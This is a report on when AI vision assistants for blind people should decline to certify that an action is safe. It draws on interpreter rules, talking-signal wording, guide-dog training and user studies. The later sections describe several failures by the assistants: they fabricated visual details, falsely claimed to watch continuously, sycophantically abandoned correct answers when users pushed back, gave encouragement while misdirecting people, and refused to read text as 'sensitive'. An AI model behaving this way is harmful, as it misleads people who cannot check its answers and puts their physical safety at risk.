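# When vision assistants should refuse to certify that a physical action is safe

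## What does it mean to certify that an action is safe?

A vision assistant is an AI system that uses images or video of a person's surroundings to answer questions or give guidance. Blind and low-vision people use them on phones and smart glasses to read labels, find doors and identify objects. Related technology helps drivers and guides robots. Many requests are only for a description, but others come just before a physical act. A person at the kerb asks, "Can I cross now?" Someone holding a bottle asks, "Is this the right pill?" An older person asks a household robot, "Is the bathroom floor wet?", and will walk in if the answer is no.

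A vision assistant can report what is visible, warn of a hazard, or certify an action, which means telling the person that a particular action is safe to take now. A single image may be enough for an accurate report and a justified warning but not nearly enough to certify an action.

| Request | Report | Warning | Certificate | What must also hold for the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I cross now?" | "A car has stopped on the left." | "A cyclist is coming from the right." | "You can cross." | No vehicle is approaching from any side, or will arrive before the person reaches the far kerb |
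| "Is this the right pill?" | "The label reads 200 mg." | "The expiry date has passed." | "Yes, take it." | The contents match the label, the dose matches the prescription, and the person has not taken it already |
| "Is the bathroom floor wet?" | "The tiles by the door look dry." | "There is a puddle by the bath." | "No, go in." | The camera has covered the whole floor, and nobody has used the shower since |

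### Why certifying is the hardest

A single sighting can establish a hazard. If the camera picks up a cyclist coming from the right, the person should wait, whatever the rest of the street looks like. But certifying that an action is safe requires that the image show everything that could matter to the action, and that nothing relevant has changed since the camera took it.

In *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, Mazor (2025) explains that to conclude something is absent, an observer has to know that they would have noticed it if it were there. For example, a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell, smells nothing and sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working. Being able to smell the mandarin strengthens the conclusion that there are no durians, even though it adds no information about the shop's stock. An assistant that certifies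 that a crossing is safe similarly needs evidence that the lens pointed the right way, that there was enough light, and that the software can detect cyclists at that distance.

Suppose that a vehicle is close enough to make crossing dangerous one time in ten. The assistant detects such a vehicle 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a warning is then correct about 91% of the time, and the chance of a dangerous vehicle after "nothing coming" is about 1.1%. If the camera covers only half of the road, detection falls to 45%. A warning is still correct about 83% of the time, but the chance of a dangerous vehicle after "nothing coming" rises to 5.8%, more than five times as high, even though the reply is worded the same. Whether either figure is low enough depends on how much harm a false all-clear (telling someone that an action is safe when it is not) does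 compared with a needless wait.

In practice, a report can function as a certificate. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and collected two weeks of diary entries in late 2024. One participant, wanting to know whether some cheese was still fresh, asked if it had any blue mould. The app replied that there was "no visible blue mold", but a friend nearby looked and found mould. The reply was worded as a report and hedged with "visible", but it works as a certificate for a person deciding whether to eat the cheese.

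*VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for grading assistants' replies to blind users, puts these failures in separate categories. One is describing an object that is not there, and another is omitting a necessary safety warning. Two more cover unjustified claims that an action is safe: stating as fact a conclusion that goes beyond the visible evidence, and giving a definite answer when the image is blurry or ambiguous.

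### Why an image may not settle the question

Often the evidence is missing because something blocks the view, the scene is too dark, or the camera points elsewhere. VizWiz is a collection of questions that blind people asked about their own photos. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, cite an earlier finding that about 38% of these questions have no reliable answer because of blur, occlusion or darkness. Pill bottles are also hard to read because the text runs round a curve. In an older test that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues describe, two reading aids recognised every word in printed material such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces.

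Better sensors do not remove the problem. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, cite two collisions at San Francisco intersections in which a driverless Waymo vehicle hit a car hidden behind a city bus (October 2023) and a cyclist hidden behind a delivery truck (February 2024). Their planning software treats every hidden area as possibly occupied. It keeps a set of positions and speeds that an unseen vehicle could have, and calculates where such a vehicle could get to in the next moments. As the view opens up, it rules out whatever the sensors would now have detected. This gives a formal guarantee against collisions, provided that hidden road users obey the traffic rules and the sensors correctly detect everything in the line of sight. A spoken "you can cross" depends on similar conditions but doesn't tell the listener what they are.

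Evidence can also mislead, which is harder to notice because the picture looks complete. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built indoor scenes with two objects of the same type but different sizes, then moved the virtual camera until the smaller object took up more of the image than the larger one. Both objects stay in full view, but their apparent sizes are misleading. Distance judgements on a street can go wrong in the same way, because a small car nearby and a large lorry further away can fill the same number of pixels. On the bathroom floor, glare can make polished tiles look wet when they are dry, and a thin film of water on matt tiles may not show at all. However, Zhang and colleagues note that a single image sometimes contains enough geometric cues to recover the true sizes.

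Some facts never appear in the image. A still photo contains no direct measurement of an approaching car's speed, and an ordinary camera does not record the temperature of a pan or the load that a shelf will bear. Wu and colleagues give household examples, such as what is inside a closed box, the floor area of a bedroom, or who put a vase on a table before the recording began. Even a perfect photo of the pill bottle's label does not establish what is in the bottle or whether its owner took a dose an hour ago. The question itself can also be flawed, as when "this pill" could refer to either of two pills in the frame, or when a person asks about crossing at a spot where there is no crossing.

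Finally, a description can be out of date by the time the user acts on it. *StreetReaderAI* (2025), which describes a tool that makes online street imagery accessible to blind people, acknowledges that its AI descriptions can depend on outdated pictures. Those pictures may be months or years old, but at the kerb even a few seconds matter, because a car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres during a four-second spoken reply. Continuous video helps only if the assistant keeps commenting on it. OpenAI added live video to ChatGPT in December 2024, and *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) reports a trial with eight blind or visually impaired people. The system did not give running descriptions during activities where the scene kept changing, so participants had to keep asking.

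### How the systems produce an answer

Several kinds of systems receive these requests. Photo apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI describe a single picture and accept follow-up questions. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) lists ChatGPT's voice mode, Google's Gemini Live and Meta AI among the general-purpose voice assistants that blind people now use through a phone or smart-glasses camera. Driver assistance systems steer and brake while a human supervises. Robots move through a building and act on what their cameras record. Most current vision assistants are built around a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and replies in text.

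Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, divides them into three parts. A visual encoder cuts the image into small squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers. A connecting component lets a language model use those numbers alongside the words of the question. The language model then computes a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the answer and repeats the step. For an image *v*, a question *q* and an answer made of the pieces *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

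p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = p(t₁ | v, q) × p(t₂ | t₁, v, q) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v, q)

No step in this procedure checks whether the picture is relevant to the question. A black frame from a covered lens is also converted into a list of numbers, and the model always produces a next word because the probabilities of the possible words add up to one. It outputs "I cannot tell" only if training has made those words a likely continuation.

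Ordinary training does little to make it likely. The standard method rewards the model for predicting the next word of the answers in its training data, and *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) observes that this objective contains no incentive to preserve the content of the image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, put a number on the weakness. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image entirely, and show that the gap in training loss is

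I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H stands for uncertainty about the answer *A*, first given the question alone and then given both the question and the image. The gap between the two is the information the image adds to the question. If nine in ten training questions about wet floors have the answer "no", the image can add at most 0.47 bits per question, compared with one bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. A model therefore loses less by ignoring the image when the answers are more predictable.

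Their second argument is about useless pictures. Training sets pair questions with images that fit them, so the training loss does not constrain how the model responds to a missing or unrelated image. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if the most likely image for that question were present. They assume this step rather than prove it, but it fits what Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage*. They removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories and gave only the questions to leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details of the nonexistent images more than 60% of the time. The same can happen when a photo fails to upload, with no sign to the user that anything went wrong.

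Newer models have since replaced those, but Asadi and colleagues found that the rate could be higher in the latest version of a model than in older ones. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) later measured rates of 57.3% to 75.0% across 14 models in *Detect Before You Leap*. In the medical questions, the invented images leaned towards disease, perhaps because people collect medical images when something is wrong. This doesn't mean they will lean towards hazards when the question is about floors and roads, where the most likely picture may well be an ordinary dry floor.

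The alternative is to abstain, which means declining to answer a question because the evidence does not settle it. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, define effective abstention similarly, as recognising that the evidence is insufficient and holding back. An assistant that abstains from certifying can still report and warn. Abstention also differs from refusing on policy grounds, as the diary study shows. The app declined 59 of the 549 questions that its photos could answer. It declined the largest group of these, requests to read text, mostly because the model classed the content as sensitive. When text was unreadable, the app tended to give a confident-sounding answer anyway.

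### Who can check the answer

A blind person often cannot check a visual answer by looking, as a sighted person can when told that the road is clear. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of 3D modelling with blind and low-vision makers, calls this gap "verification asymmetry".

Blind people have other ways to check what visual assistance apps tell them. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 26 blind people who regularly use these apps. One participant shakes cans to tell beans from corn. Another asked an app to read out an office phone's extension number, then dialled it and reached the school counsellor instead. Participants also compared apps with one another, asked sighted people when the stakes were high, and avoided tasks that were error-prone and hard to verify, such as looking for stains on clothes. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived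 Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) also reports that inconsistencies between a model's responses can reveal likely errors. But some of Alharbi's participants could not tell whether a wrong answer came from the software or from how they had aimed the camera, because they couldn't know what it had captured.

These methods suit some requests better than others. A person can test a floor by hand or ask a pharmacist to read a label. They can also listen for traffic, and *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of navigation aids, points out that hearing detects objects outside any camera's field of view. But someone at the kerb has little time to consult anyone, and can only confirm "you can cross" conclusively by crossing.

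Users also keep trusting an app when they don't notice its errors. Participants in the diary study rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average, although 22.2% of its responses to answerable questions were partly or wholly incorrect. The few low ratings typically followed mistakes that participants had discovered by acting on the answer or asking someone sighted.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does. They note that time pressure or workload can lead people to rely on a system regardless of how much they trust it. Over-reliance means following an AI's answer when it is wrong, as when a pedestrian steps out on a false all-clear. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct answer, as when someone throws away good food after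 the assistant reads the date correctly. Ibrahim and colleagues also use a broader sense of over-reliance, in which people rely on a system beyond what its capabilities warrant. If an assistant certifies a crossing without evidence and the road happens to be empty, a pedestrian who follows its answer has over-relied only in the broader sense, because the answer was correct. On a quiet street, an assistant that always answered "safe" would be right most of the time, so its users would have few chances to learn that its answers did not depend on the traffic.

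## What do existing aids for blind travellers decline to say?

Blind people used canes, dogs, talking signals and sighted help long before vision assistants, and the organisations behind those aids have already had to decide what to tell a traveller at a kerb. Most describe the crossing or report the signal but don't certify that it is safe to cross, so the traveller decides whether to go. Their reasons differ, and some have worked out in detail what should happen after they decline to certify.

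### Human interpreters

Aira, a US company, connects blind and low-vision people to paid interpreters who look through the caller's phone camera. Aira tells its customers that before a crossing, an interpreter can describe how many lanes there are, whether the route across runs straight or at an angle, and anything in the way at the near or far kerb, but cannot predict when it is safe to cross.

Aira's *Our Terms of Service* (2021) states that interpreters "cannot and will not" tell a user whether a situation is safe or unsafe, and prohibits them from saying whether it is safe to cross a street. They may give the colour of the light, and they may read out a pedestrian signal if they can see it clearly. Aira's stated reason is that an interpreter is somewhere else and so can never judge how safe the user's situation is. The ban therefore applies however clear the video is, and interpreters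 don't have to judge each street separately.

Read literally, the ban covers "unsafe" as well as "safe", which is odd, because seeing a single hazard can justify a warning. An interpreter could presumably still report that a cyclist is coming from the right and let the user draw the conclusion, but the terms do not explicitly allow this.

Once the user steps into the road, the interpreter stays silent by default until they reach the other side. The user can ask for basic information, such as whether they are veering, what is in their path and how far away the opposite kerb is, and the interpreter answers briefly. The interpreter otherwise stays silent because blind pedestrians track traffic by sound, and a voice in the ear interferes with that even when the information is accurate.

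Aira also separates describing from guiding in its staff training. Since June 2024 new interpreters have had to earn a navigation certificate, and Aira routes navigation calls to those who hold it. If a user starts walking during another type of call, an uncertified interpreter can keep describing the surroundings but must say that they are not trained to give directions or help the user avoid objects.

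Aira's terms define an "Agent" as either a person or "an autonomous bot", so the crossing rule, as written, already applies to software. The company set a broader limit for a trial in which human interpreters supervised an AI. Its *Project Astra Trusted Tester Terms of Service* states that the trial is not intended for outdoor navigation at all.

Be My Eyes, an app best known for connecting blind users with sighted volunteers, also connects them with orientation and mobility specialists, who teach blind people to travel safely with a cane, a guide dog and their hearing. Under Guide Dogs NSW/ACT's *Be My Eyes Safety Guidelines* (2026), the Australian organisation's specialists will not engage with a user who is crossing a road, walking on stairs, or getting on or off public transport. Aira's interpreters, by contrast, answer if the user asks during a crossing. The Guide Dogs specialists also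 "will not support users with decision making", although they can provide extra visual information for the user to consider.

Guide Dogs NSW/ACT explains that the specialists decline because they lack information, although they are qualified to teach street crossing. They cannot see the environment around the user and are often unfamiliar with the place. Because the service is anonymous, they also don't know how much the user can see, whether the user has a cane, or how well the user travels. When specialists cannot give adequate visual help, they try to help the user find someone nearby.

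Rules like these also protect the organisations. Aira's terms make users "completely and entirely responsible" for their own safety and limit the company's liability. A sighted friend at the kerb would often say "go", but the friend can look both ways, listen, notice whether a driver is slowing down, and grab the traveller's arm. An interpreter looking through a phone can do little of this, which would justify the rule even if nobody could sue.

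### Talking signals

Accessible pedestrian signals use sound and vibration to indicate to blind people when the walk sign is on. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets the rules for them in its national manual on traffic signs and signals. Caltrans' *Accessible Pedestrian Signals and Detectors* (2026) is California's version of the relevant chapter, based on the 2023 national edition. It contains model messages for crossings with signals, and FHWA's *Interim Approval 21* (2018) adds one for crossings with only flashing yellow beacons.

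| State of the crossing | Model message | What the pedestrian still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Walk sign on, with traffic moving alongside | "Broadway. Walk sign is on to cross Broadway." | Vehicles turning across the crossing, and drivers running the red light |
| Walk sign on for every crossing at once | "Walk sign is on for all crossings." | Drivers running the red light, or turning on red where the law allows it |
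| Walk sign off | "Wait to cross Broadway at Grand." | Whether the walk sign has come on |
| No signal, beacons flashing | "Yellow lights are flashing." | Whether drivers are stopping, or there is a long enough gap |

Caltrans advises against spoken walk messages that state or imply a command, such as "Cross Broadway now", or that tell pedestrians it is "safe to cross", because pedestrians are always responsible for checking the actual traffic. Its manual classes this advice as guidance, which is weaker than a mandatory standard. One of the manual's mandatory standards requires any spoken walk message to make clear that the walk interval is in effect and which crossing it applies to.

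An accessible pedestrian signal can report its own state much more reliably than a camera can report the state of a street. The equipment that turns on the walk sign also triggers the message, so the message is almost certain to be true. But it isn't enough to certify that crossing is safe. Under the 2009 edition of FHWA's Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the walking-person symbol means only that a pedestrian may start to cross, and the equipment can't detect whether a driver is about to turn.

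Flashing beacons give an aid even less basis for saying it is safe to cross, because they draw drivers' attention to a crossing but don't show them a red light. FHWA's 2018 approval cites research in which the share of drivers who gave way varied widely between sites and fell as low as 19%. At such a site, a pedestrian who mistook the beacon for a walk signal would step out in front of drivers who mostly don't stop. The recommended message therefore reports only the lights, and FHWA bars these devices from using the vibrations and rapid ticking that mean "walk" elsewhere. According to roundabout-tech's copy of the current national text, *Part 4L Rectangular Rapid Flashing Beacons*, the sign at the push button now also tells pedestrians to wait for a gap in traffic.

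The wording of the walk messages goes back to research by the mobility specialists Billie Louise Bentzen, Janet Barlow and Lukas Franck. Reeder's *What Should the APS Messages Say?* recounts that they worked on a panel with a traffic engineer, a signal manufacturer and representatives of two organisations of blind and low-vision people. The panel considered it essential that a walk message give the status of the signal without telling anyone to cross or implying that crossing would be safe. It also rejected any message that could mislead someone who heard only part of it. For example, a message played while the walk sign is off must not begin with "to cross", because a listener who missed the "to" would hear "cross".

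In 2001 the researchers gave a survey to 170 visually impaired pedestrians and mailed it to 160 professionals. *Speech messages*, a page from an older national guide to these signals, describes one disagreement that the survey uncovered. Engineers generally took "Howard Street, WALK sign" to refer to people travelling alongside Howard Street. Blind pedestrians and mobility specialists took it to mean that the WALK sign was on for crossing Howard Street. If an engineer had programmed a signal with the engineers' meaning, a blind listener could have walked into Howard Street while its traffic was moving, even though the message was true as the engineer meant it.

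The researchers eventually questioned whether speech was the right medium. Many older blind people have hearing loss, traffic drowns out words, and non-native English speakers may misunderstand them. The manual now requires a ticking tone for the walk signal in most places and reserves speech for corners where two signals stand less than 10 feet apart. The survey measured preferences and comprehension, so the case for these rules rests on expert judgement about how people could misunderstand a message rather than on collision counts.

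### Crossings without a signal

Where no light or stop sign controls the traffic, a pedestrian must either rely on drivers to give way or wait for a gap long enough to cross. *Teaching Street Crossing at Streets and Lanes* (Sauerburger and Wall Emerson, 2022), a position paper approved by the mobility teachers' professional association, sets out what those teachers should cover. Students learn that in some places they can hear or see vehicles early enough to be confident of a gap. In other places they cannot, even when the street is quiet and nothing seems to be coming. The profession calls these "situations of uncertainty".

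Whether a blind student can rely on silence to identify a gap in traffic depends on how long they need to cross and how much warning they get of an approaching vehicle. Suppose the crossing takes eight seconds and cars travel at 50 km/h, covering about 111 metres in that time. If a bend in the road means the student first hears cars at 60 metres, they get just over four seconds of warning. Silence then shows only that no car is within 60 metres, and one still out of earshot could arrive when the student is halfway across. On a straight road where the student hears cars at 150 metres, the same silence is good evidence of a gap.

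Students therefore have to assess their own hearing and vision before they draw conclusions from silence. Sauerburger and Wall Emerson want them to know how masking sounds, background noise and lighting affect what they can detect. Sauerburger published objective timing methods for these crossings in 1989. Warning time also matters for cameras, and a spoken answer uses some of it. If an assistant takes four seconds to reply and the user needs eight to cross, the system would have to detect a car travelling at 50 km/h from about 167 metres away, in every direction a car could come from.

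After learning to recognise an uncertain place, students learn to estimate the risk of crossing there. They consider how likely it is that an undetected vehicle could reach them before they finish crossing, and that its driver would fail to give way and seriously injure them. They decide for themselves how much risk to accept, and if the risk is higher than that, they look for an alternative. They can move away from a parked van that blocks the sound, walk to a junction with a signal, or ask a passer-by for help. Someone who needs a bus on the far side can board on the near side and ride to the end of the line and back.

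Another strategy is for the traveller to start crossing when it is quiet and turn back if they hear any vehicle before reaching the middle of the road. This works only if they can hear well enough to know that at least half of the street is clear, can tell when they are halfway, and can return to the kerb quickly, which may not be possible with a guide dog. They also need to hear traffic throughout the crossing, which is one more reason for an interpreter to keep quiet.

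### Guide dogs

A guide dog's handler, not the dog, decides when to cross a street. The handler listens to the traffic and gives the command "forward" when vehicles are moving parallel to the crossing, as The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* explains. The dog watches for vehicles that enter the crossing anyway, such as a car turning right on red, and disobeys the command if one threatens the handler. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience, which also includes refusing a command to step off the edge of a subway platform.

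When a guide dog refuses a command, it should stay put no matter how strongly the handler urges it on, according to Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience*. The article says trainers taught this with unpleasant stimuli 20 or 30 years ago. Schools now describe a gentler method. Guide Dogs for the Blind teaches the skill in the third phase of training, after the dog has passed tests of basic guiding and obedience, and lets the dog either refuse or move in a safer direction (*Focus on the Phases*). In an example from Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025), a handler gives the forward command as a silent electric scooter goes by, and the trainer praises the dog for waiting.

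The skill can fade, so handlers have to maintain it. Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), a handout from a US guide dog school, describes an exercise to practise about once per walk. The handler stops at a quiet side road and waits for a car to approach on the near side. Just before it passes, the handler says "forward" but leaves out the usual hand signal, which could alarm the driver. The dog should refuse, and the handler praises it. If the dog starts to move, the handler holds it back and says "No, watch!" Then they reassess the road and cross normally once it is clear. Handlers must never try this with traffic on the far side, because they would have to walk into the road.

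Pilot Dogs describes two ways the training can go wrong. Some dogs become so wary that they "stick" at kerbs, and the handler should then suspend the exercise for a few days. Other dogs lose the habit of refusing. If a handler steps out while saying "forward", or pulls the dog into the road, the dog learns that the handler wants instant obedience and stops checking. Developers could make the same mistake with a vision assistant if they rewarded it for prompt, agreeable answers. The makers of robotic guide dogs also have to choose how far a machine should resist a command.

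A guide dog that keeps walking has not certified that the road is safe to cross. Pilot Dogs tells handlers that they are responsible for ensuring it is safe to enter the street, and that the dog's job is to take evasive action. It says that expecting a dog to assess traffic accurately is unreasonable, and warns that "a correct response can never be guaranteed". The handler should treat a refusal as a reason to stop, but should not treat obedience as evidence that nothing is coming. This suits an observer that can spot some dangers and miss others. The weakness is that a dog behaves the same way when the road is clear as when it has failed to notice a car, so the handler's safety still depends on hearing the cars the dog misses.

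### What AI products tell their users

AI products set two kinds of limits. A standing disclaimer appears in the terms, on a help page or when the app first opens, and applies to every answer. A refusal responds to a particular question or image. Only the refusal helps users decide which answers to doubt, because the disclaimer is the same whether the photo is sharp or completely dark.

Be My Eyes launched its assistant, Be My AI, in 2023. *Announcing 'Be My AI'* (2023) states that the assistant is no substitute for a cane, a guide dog or any other aid to safe travel, and warns that it may invent details or give wrong answers. On its help page, Be My Eyes tells people not to use the assistant for scanning medicines, reading dosages or "other safety issues". This firm rule applies to the user, and the page doesn't describe the app refusing when someone photographs a pill bottle anyway.

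The help page does describe a refusal in the moment for poor images. If the picture is out of focus, badly framed or too dark, the app prompts the user for another. In low light on an iPhone, it may also suggest calling a sighted volunteer. Both responses depend on the model detecting that the image is inadequate, and the app in the diary study tended to answer despite poor images.

General-purpose assistants have broader warnings. ChatGPT still offered live video in late October 2026, but only in the older "Advanced" version of its voice mode. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. It has no warning about walking or crossing roads, though it tells drivers who use ChatGPT through a car's display to set up the app before driving and avoid interacting with their phone while the vehicle is moving. A disclaimer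 can also fail to reach the people who most need it. ChatGPT's video mode displayed a warning that screen readers could not read.

Guided Vision, a feature of Google's Gemini Live, gives audio cues while the user shares their camera. Google's *Talk naturally with Gemini Live* suggests using it to read a small label or understand what is around you. In both cases the user is asking for a description, but someone about to act may take that description as confirmation that the action is safe.

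OKO, a free crossing app, has a much narrower purpose. It uses a phone's camera to find the pedestrian signal across the street, then beeps and vibrates slowly for "don't walk" and faster for "walk". Its developer, the Belgian company AYES, describes the service in its *Terms of Use* (2023) as informing users of the walk, don't walk and countdown signs. Synapse ITS (2025) announced in July that it had bought the app to complement its Polara brand of accessible pedestrian signals. The app gives much the same information as those signals, but it has to recognise the sign in an image, whereas a roadside signal gets its state directly from the traffic controller.

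In *Does OKO Have the Green Light in the Blindness Community?*, Jackson tested the OKO app as a blind traveller and mobility instructor. Users must agree that the app is only a supplement to their other skills, and the company advises using it only in daylight. Jackson found it difficult to line up the phone, but once he had, the app reported signal changes well. He cautions travellers against leaving their crossing decisions to it.

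OKO also goes quiet when it can no longer detect the signal. The developer presents this as a way to help users walk straight, since silence is supposed to mean they are veering. But Jackson often lost the feedback while walking more or less straight, probably because his hand was unsteady. The silence is a kind of abstention, but a person in the middle of the road can't tell from it whether to turn, hold the phone still or ignore the silence.

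Two users of the OKO app treat the same beep differently. In *A New Accessible Pedestrian Signal for Blind Travelers*, Girma filmed herself using the app with her guide dog. When the beeping speeds up, she puts the phone in her pocket and gives the "forward" command herself, so the dog can still refuse. She also asks how reliable the app is. A reviewer on the App Store's *Oko* page writes that when the signal changes to walk, "I am immediately notified and can proceed across the street".

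## How do today's assistants fail blind people on the move?

*Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* reports a University of Michigan study in which six blind people and two people with low vision used ChatGPT's live video mode. In two-hour sessions, participants compared spice bottles, searched a room for an umbrella, tried to find the stairs or the lift, and looked for a sheltered bench outdoors. Two researchers walked with them and stepped in when safety required it. No task involved crossing a road, so mistakes usually delayed participants rather than injuring them, but the same mistakes would be more dangerous at a kerb.

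### Silence after an offer to speak

One participant asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label on a spice bottle. It replied that it would, then said nothing while he turned the bottle all the way round. Another participant suspected that ChatGPT only described things when asked. It told him that it could see the camera feed in real time and that there was "No need to ask specific questions". It described the view once, then stayed silent as he panned across the room, and he said it was lying to him.

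All eight participants tried and failed to get a running description. One woman asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before the system found it.

When the task involves a spice bottle, the assistant's silence wastes a minute. But another participant asked ChatGPT to tell her when there were obstacles in the way. If an assistant agrees and then says nothing, the user will reasonably conclude that the path is clear, even when it isn't. Aira's interpreters also keep quiet while a user crosses a road, but Aira tells users beforehand that interpreters will not judge whether crossing is safe, so users are unlikely to mistake this silence for approval.

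These failures come partly from product design. ChatGPT's live video took turns with the user, so it could not interrupt with a warning. A review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*, reported in December 2026, found that commercial systems generally don't interrupt users to warn them of hazards or indicate how reliable an answer is.

Zandi and colleagues report that continuous audio alerts can overload the senses that blind travellers depend on and make their navigation measurably worse. They argue that canes and guide dogs have lasted partly because they leave the traveller's hearing free. An assistant would therefore have to pick out the few hazards worth interrupting for, which is harder than narrating everything in view.

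### Guesses based on typical places

Every participant complained about ChatGPT's directions, which were mostly inaccurate or unclear. It told one woman that it could see a staircase behind her leading to the first floor. Her camera was pointing forwards, and the researchers found no staircase behind her when they checked their video. ChatGPT also lost track of where people had been, telling one participant to turn round and go back when she had already turned to face the right way.

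Some answers came from general knowledge rather than the camera. When one participant was looking for the lift, ChatGPT told her it should be behind the wooden door she was facing. When she asked why, it said it had assumed this from typical building layouts. It told another participant that the umbrella was "inside your bed", in a room without a bed. Asked about the calories in some juice cartons, it gave a typical range of 150 to 170 per serving, but the cartons in the test had 35 or 100.

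These replies fit Ahmed and colleagues' suggestion that a model without a useful image answers as if it had seen the most likely one. The most likely image of a corridor would rarely include a ladder lying across the floor.

ChatGPT's wording didn't reliably separate guesses from observations. "Should be behind the door" at least suggested an inference, but ChatGPT introduced the nonexistent staircase with "I see", so a user who had learned to distrust "should" and "usually" would still have believed it was there.

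When ChatGPT said it lacked information, it sometimes asked the participant to look. It asked one blind woman whether she could read the ingredients on a label, and suggested to the woman at the wooden door that a sign or button panel would confirm its guess. Several participants told it they were blind, but it often kept giving instructions that only a sighted person could follow. Declining to guess is better than inventing an answer, but it helps little if the suggested check requires sight.

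### Agreement and encouragement

One participant held up two spray bottles, and ChatGPT correctly told her that both were ruby grapefruit. She asked whether it was sure the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, and it replied that if the label said so, that was the scent. When she asked what the label said, it told her the scent was "definitely peppermint citrus". She then asked where ruby grapefruit had come from, and it said it had misspoken.

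Someone who can't see the label has good reason to ask "Are you sure?", but here the system responded by changing a correct answer to a wrong one. With two medicine bottles, double-checking could have led the user to the wrong drug. The participant thought the problem was broader, because the system tended to assume there were signs if she asked whether there were any. At a kerb, asking "It's clear now, isn't it?" could prompt a yes in the same way.

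ChatGPT also encouraged people while it was misdirecting them, with phrases such as "You're doing great! Keep going". One participant worried about someone hearing this just as they were about to step off an edge. "Keep going" implies that the next few steps are safe. The panel that worked on messages for talking signals rejected wording that told pedestrians to cross, and "Keep going" has the same fault.

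When the video mode opened, an on-screen warning briefly told users not to use live navigation or "make decisions that may impact your health or safety". Screen readers could not read the warning, so blind users got only the encouragement that followed, while sighted users had at least a chance to see the warning first.

In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025), Kim, An and colleagues asked six blind or low-vision people what they wanted from descriptions of street scenes. Participants preferred a brief overview followed by details, with concrete directions and distances in metres or steps. They disliked generic warnings to watch out for cars or pedestrians, which GPT-4o mini often added. Such warnings can't help a person decide what to do on a particular street because they apply to all streets.

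The participants also rated how afraid the descriptions would make them, and the models did well. But feeling less afraid is only an improvement if the description is right, and a false all-clear would probably score well too. For the larger dataset they built afterwards, Kim and colleagues dropped the fear rating and instead had sighted people check each image for physical hazards and invented content.

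### Distances, obstacles and steps

A trial with eight people can reveal kinds of failure but not how common they are. To measure that, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*, photographed rooms and outdoor spaces with a fixed camera, moved chairs and obstacles around, and asked each model each question about the images 100 times.

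When asked which of two chairs was closer, GPT-4V, an early vision model from OpenAI, chose correctly 97% of the time for one photo but 61% of the time for its mirror image. For another pair of similar chairs, mirroring the photo raised its accuracy from 13% to 81%. Mirroring doesn't change any distances, so the model must have been responding partly to which side the chair was on. Its successor, GPT-4o, scored 99% or 100% on every version.

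Another question was whether a scene contained any vacant seats, with a chair counted as taken if it had a coat or bag on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always answered that there was a free seat, so it was right whenever the chair was empty and wrong whenever it was taken. A test with only empty chairs would have made it look perfect, and a test of "the path is clear" would mislead in the same way if it included only clear paths. Even GPT-4o, which did best overall, fell from 95% to 7% when the researchers rearranged a laptop and a backpack.

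Asking again would not always have exposed these errors. In one scene with three chairs, Claude counted two in all 100 attempts.

Li and colleagues then asked the models to guide someone to an empty chair with objects in the way. For each reply, two graduate students judged whether the model had correctly detected the obstacles and warned about them. GPT-4o succeeded in 84% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 82% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 64%. Even the best model therefore failed about one time in six, on still photos without motion blur or moving traffic.

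Most of these models run on remote servers, which adds delay and requires a connection. Choudhary, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Small yet Assistive*, trained a model small enough to run on a mid-range phone, using descriptions written by a larger model as examples. All of its 458 test descriptions contained directions and distances, but only 66% contained words about moving hazards and 5% mentioned a change of level such as a step or kerb.

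Choudhary and colleagues describe these as gaps in detection, but the figures come from counting keywords. If few of the test videos contained steps, a model that noticed every one would still score low, so the 5% does not mean that the trained model missed 95% of steps. Comparing the model before and after training is more useful. Mentions of distance rose from 45% to 100%, while mentions of steps rose only from 4% to 5%. The training videos contained few stairs and kerbs for the model to learn from.

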